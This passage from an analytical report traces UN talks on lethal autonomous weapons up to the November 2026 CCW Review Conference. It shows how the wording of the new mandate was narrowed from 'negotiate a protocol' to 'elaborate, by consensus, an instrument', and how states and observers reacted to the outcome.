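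An agreed definition would fill one of the main gaps in A/79/88. On human control and prohibitions, the GGE had been moving toward what many states had asked for in their replies. Stop Killer Robots wrote in late 2025 that delegations had found common ground on the need for both prohibitions and regulations, and on many elements of meaningful human control. It would be wrong to credit the report with this, because the GGE received its drafting mandate before the UN asked for replies, the two-tier idea was already circulating, and many of the same governments contributed to both the report and the GGE's draft.

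The common ground may not have survived the last week either. The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text dating from May 2025 to the opening of the final session, not the version the session produced. Løvold later described the adopted report as heavily watered down. He works for Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work in favour of a treaty, so his judgement is not neutral. But the states most opposed to a treaty were active. Automated Decision Research counted only three states that had spoken ten times or more by the last morning of formal meetings: Russia, the United States and South Korea.

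### The November 2026 review conference

The GGE's mandate was ending, and the parties had to decide at the Seventh Review Conference what should follow. Seven countries from several regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Both plans would have missed Guterres's deadline. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

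The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia had used similar objections to disrupt the CCW's annual meeting in 2024. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

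Delegates spent the last two days and a night on a few words of the new mandate. The most detailed account, Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), gives the following sequence.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Peru's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
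| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Removing the word "protocol" mattered most, because a CCW protocol binds the states that join it. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word during the night, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still rejected "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

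Cutting the last phrase removed the only reference to anything like the two-tier approach. States may still propose prohibitions in the coming talks, but the wording that Løvold quotes doesn't commit them to including any. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" is probably less important in itself. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. In that case, though, the Assembly had specified a convention from the start.

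Reactions depended on what people compared the outcome with. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the parties had failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the deal was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

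The diplomat's view seems about right. The 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and the parties have now agreed to produce the instrument itself within two years. But they must still agree on it by consensus, and they have again left open whether it will be legally binding. Russia or the United States can therefore take part in the drafting until 2028 and then refuse to adopt the result as a protocol.
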